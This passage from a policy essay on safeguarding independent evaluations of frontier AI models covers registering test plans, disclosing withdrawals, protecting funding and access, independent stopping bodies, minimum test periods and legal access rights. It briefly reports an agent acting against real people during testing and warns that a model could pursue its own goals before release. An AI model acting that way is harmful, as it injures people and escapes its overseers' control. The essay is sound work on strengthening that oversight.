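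Red teams may also object that they can't plan their work in detail, because each discovery suggests what to try next. They could register the number of people and days instead of the prompts, and record later changes with dates and reasons.

When the developer sets the timetable, an evaluator may have to plan a smaller evaluation than it considers adequate. SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra work to fit the time available. If an evaluator registers only the reduced plan and completes it, the registry will show a finished evaluation without showing what was cut. The evaluator should therefore also register how much time and testing it would have considered adequate.

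A rule on withdrawals would require the evaluator or developer to disclose every evaluation that began, including those that produced no report. Suppose 50 evaluations begin and 45 produce reports, three of which describe a serious failure. Readers who see only the reports will calculate a rate of 6.7% and won't know that anything is missing. If they know about the other five, they can work out that between 6% and 16% of all 50 had a serious failure.

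Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the US administration did not plan to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, including which models it covers. When a government keeps this information private, outsiders don't know which models should have been reviewed, so they can't notice when a review is missing.

METR's pilot let developers leave quietly (section 4), and they may refuse to take part in an evaluation that doesn't. They may have innocent reasons for leaving and fear that the public will assume the worst. To meet part of this objection, the evaluator could wait to disclose the withdrawal until the model is released, or for six months if it hasn't been released by then, and include a sentence of explanation from the developer. A voluntary rule still wouldn't cover companies that refuse to start an evaluation, but an evaluator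 can adopt one now at little expense.

### Protecting the money and the decision to stop

An evaluation is safer from budget cuts if the tested company can't withdraw the money. SecureBio accepts funding from companies for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the results. That rules out the most obvious pressure, but a company could still stop paying for another reason. A stronger agreement would require the company to deposit the full cost with a third party before testing starts, which would pay it out on fixed dates.

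Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. No single company could then cut off funding for the evaluator testing its model, although the companies could still reduce the fund together. The proposal argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support enough of this work. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could set up the fund. The Forum agrees that assessors need sustainable funding.

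Evaluators also need access to the model, which funding can't replace. METR takes no payment from AI companies but has said that its free use of their products gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An agreement that protects only the budget would leave the developer free to close the evaluator's account or lower its token cap. The agreement should therefore give the model version, access dates and computing allowance the same protection as the budget.

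An independent body, like the monitoring committee of a medical trial (section 5), could also protect an evaluation by deciding whether it stops. The body could see interim results, but the developer's managers could not. A developer that wanted to end testing for commercial reasons would have to ask the body, which would record the request and its own decision.

Security concerns make this harder than it is in medicine. When the AI Security Institute discovered that an agent was acting against real people and organisations, it ended all runs within an hour (section 4). Most committees can't act that quickly, so the evaluator and the developer both need the power to pause testing immediately. The independent body could then decide whether the evaluation resumes, and under what conditions, so that an emergency pause doesn't become permanent without a decision.

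Developers also have good reasons to monitor outside testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access could leak secrets or misuse a model that has no safeguards. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a think-tank report supported by Google, describes the security risks of different kinds of access and ways to control them. A developer could let its security staff watch for misuse while keeping the scores from anyone who decides on releases or access. Outsiders would find this separation hard to verify, and in a small company the same person may do both jobs.

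Temporary accounts that close automatically, a common security measure that Charnock and colleagues mention, can cut an evaluation short. If an account expires on the last planned day, any delay reduces the time left for testing. Setting it to expire a week later would have little downside and would leave time to make up for bugs or a model that arrives late.

Finding people for the independent body would also be difficult. The safety engineer Robin Bloomfield told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with AI companies during their careers. Members could declare those ties and stay out of decisions about former employers, but the rule can't be too strict because there are only some dozens of evaluation organisations worldwide.

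### Minimum test periods and regular assessments

A minimum test period would keep developers from releasing a model before evaluators have had a set time with it. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer periods let evaluators design tests for a particular model, debug them and rerun them. This should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

The period should begin when the evaluators receive the version that the developer intends to release. Otherwise evaluators may have to repeat most of their tests near the end, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (section 2). But restarting the period after every change would discourage developers from fixing safety problems found during testing. The evaluator can probably best judge which changes require more time.

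Developers object to the delay and the cost. A company that releases a model every two months would spend nearly half its time waiting if each model needed 20 business days of testing, although it could work on the next model meanwhile. Its staff would also have to support the evaluators for longer. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to let developers choose the timing and depth of outside assessments according to the model and the risk. That flexibility makes sense for minor updates, but it lets a company decide how much its own model is tested.

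Longer periods would strain evaluators too. A team that works on one model at a time can test about 50 models a year if each takes five business days, but only 12 if each takes 20. Requiring the longer period for every model could therefore leave more models without any outside test. It would be better to reserve the full period for models likely to bring new dangers, as judged by criteria that the developer can't change just before a release.

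A minimum that applies only to public release also fails to cover dangers that arise earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that before any release, staff could misuse a model, thieves could steal it, or the model could pursue goals of its own. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* cautions against delaying public release unless developers also delay development and internal use. Otherwise a company could spend the test period using the model to build its successor.

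The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using its models widely inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes a step in this direction, a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. If the evaluation does block use, running out of time delays internal use instead of ending the tests. But OpenAI controls the process, so it could still shorten the evaluation. Giving outside evaluators the same role would bring them in earlier, when the model changes more often and a leak could do more commercial damage.

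Regular assessments avoid much of the pressure from release dates. An evaluator could examine a company's strongest models and its safety practices every six months, whatever the company was about to release. Work left unfinished in one round could continue in the next, provided the company kept the old model available. But a model released just after one round could be in use for almost six months before the next, so regular assessments are better suited to slow work, such as human studies and reviews of a company's monitoring, than to a decision about one model.

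All these rules are weaker if a developer can refuse access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would give the European Commission, as regulator, the same levels of access as a developer's own employees, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

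A legal right of access would stop a developer from ending a government evaluation at will, but the evaluation could still end for other non-scientific reasons, because governments cut budgets and change priorities. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute (section 2). A government evaluator with legal access should therefore also register its plans and explain why it stopped.
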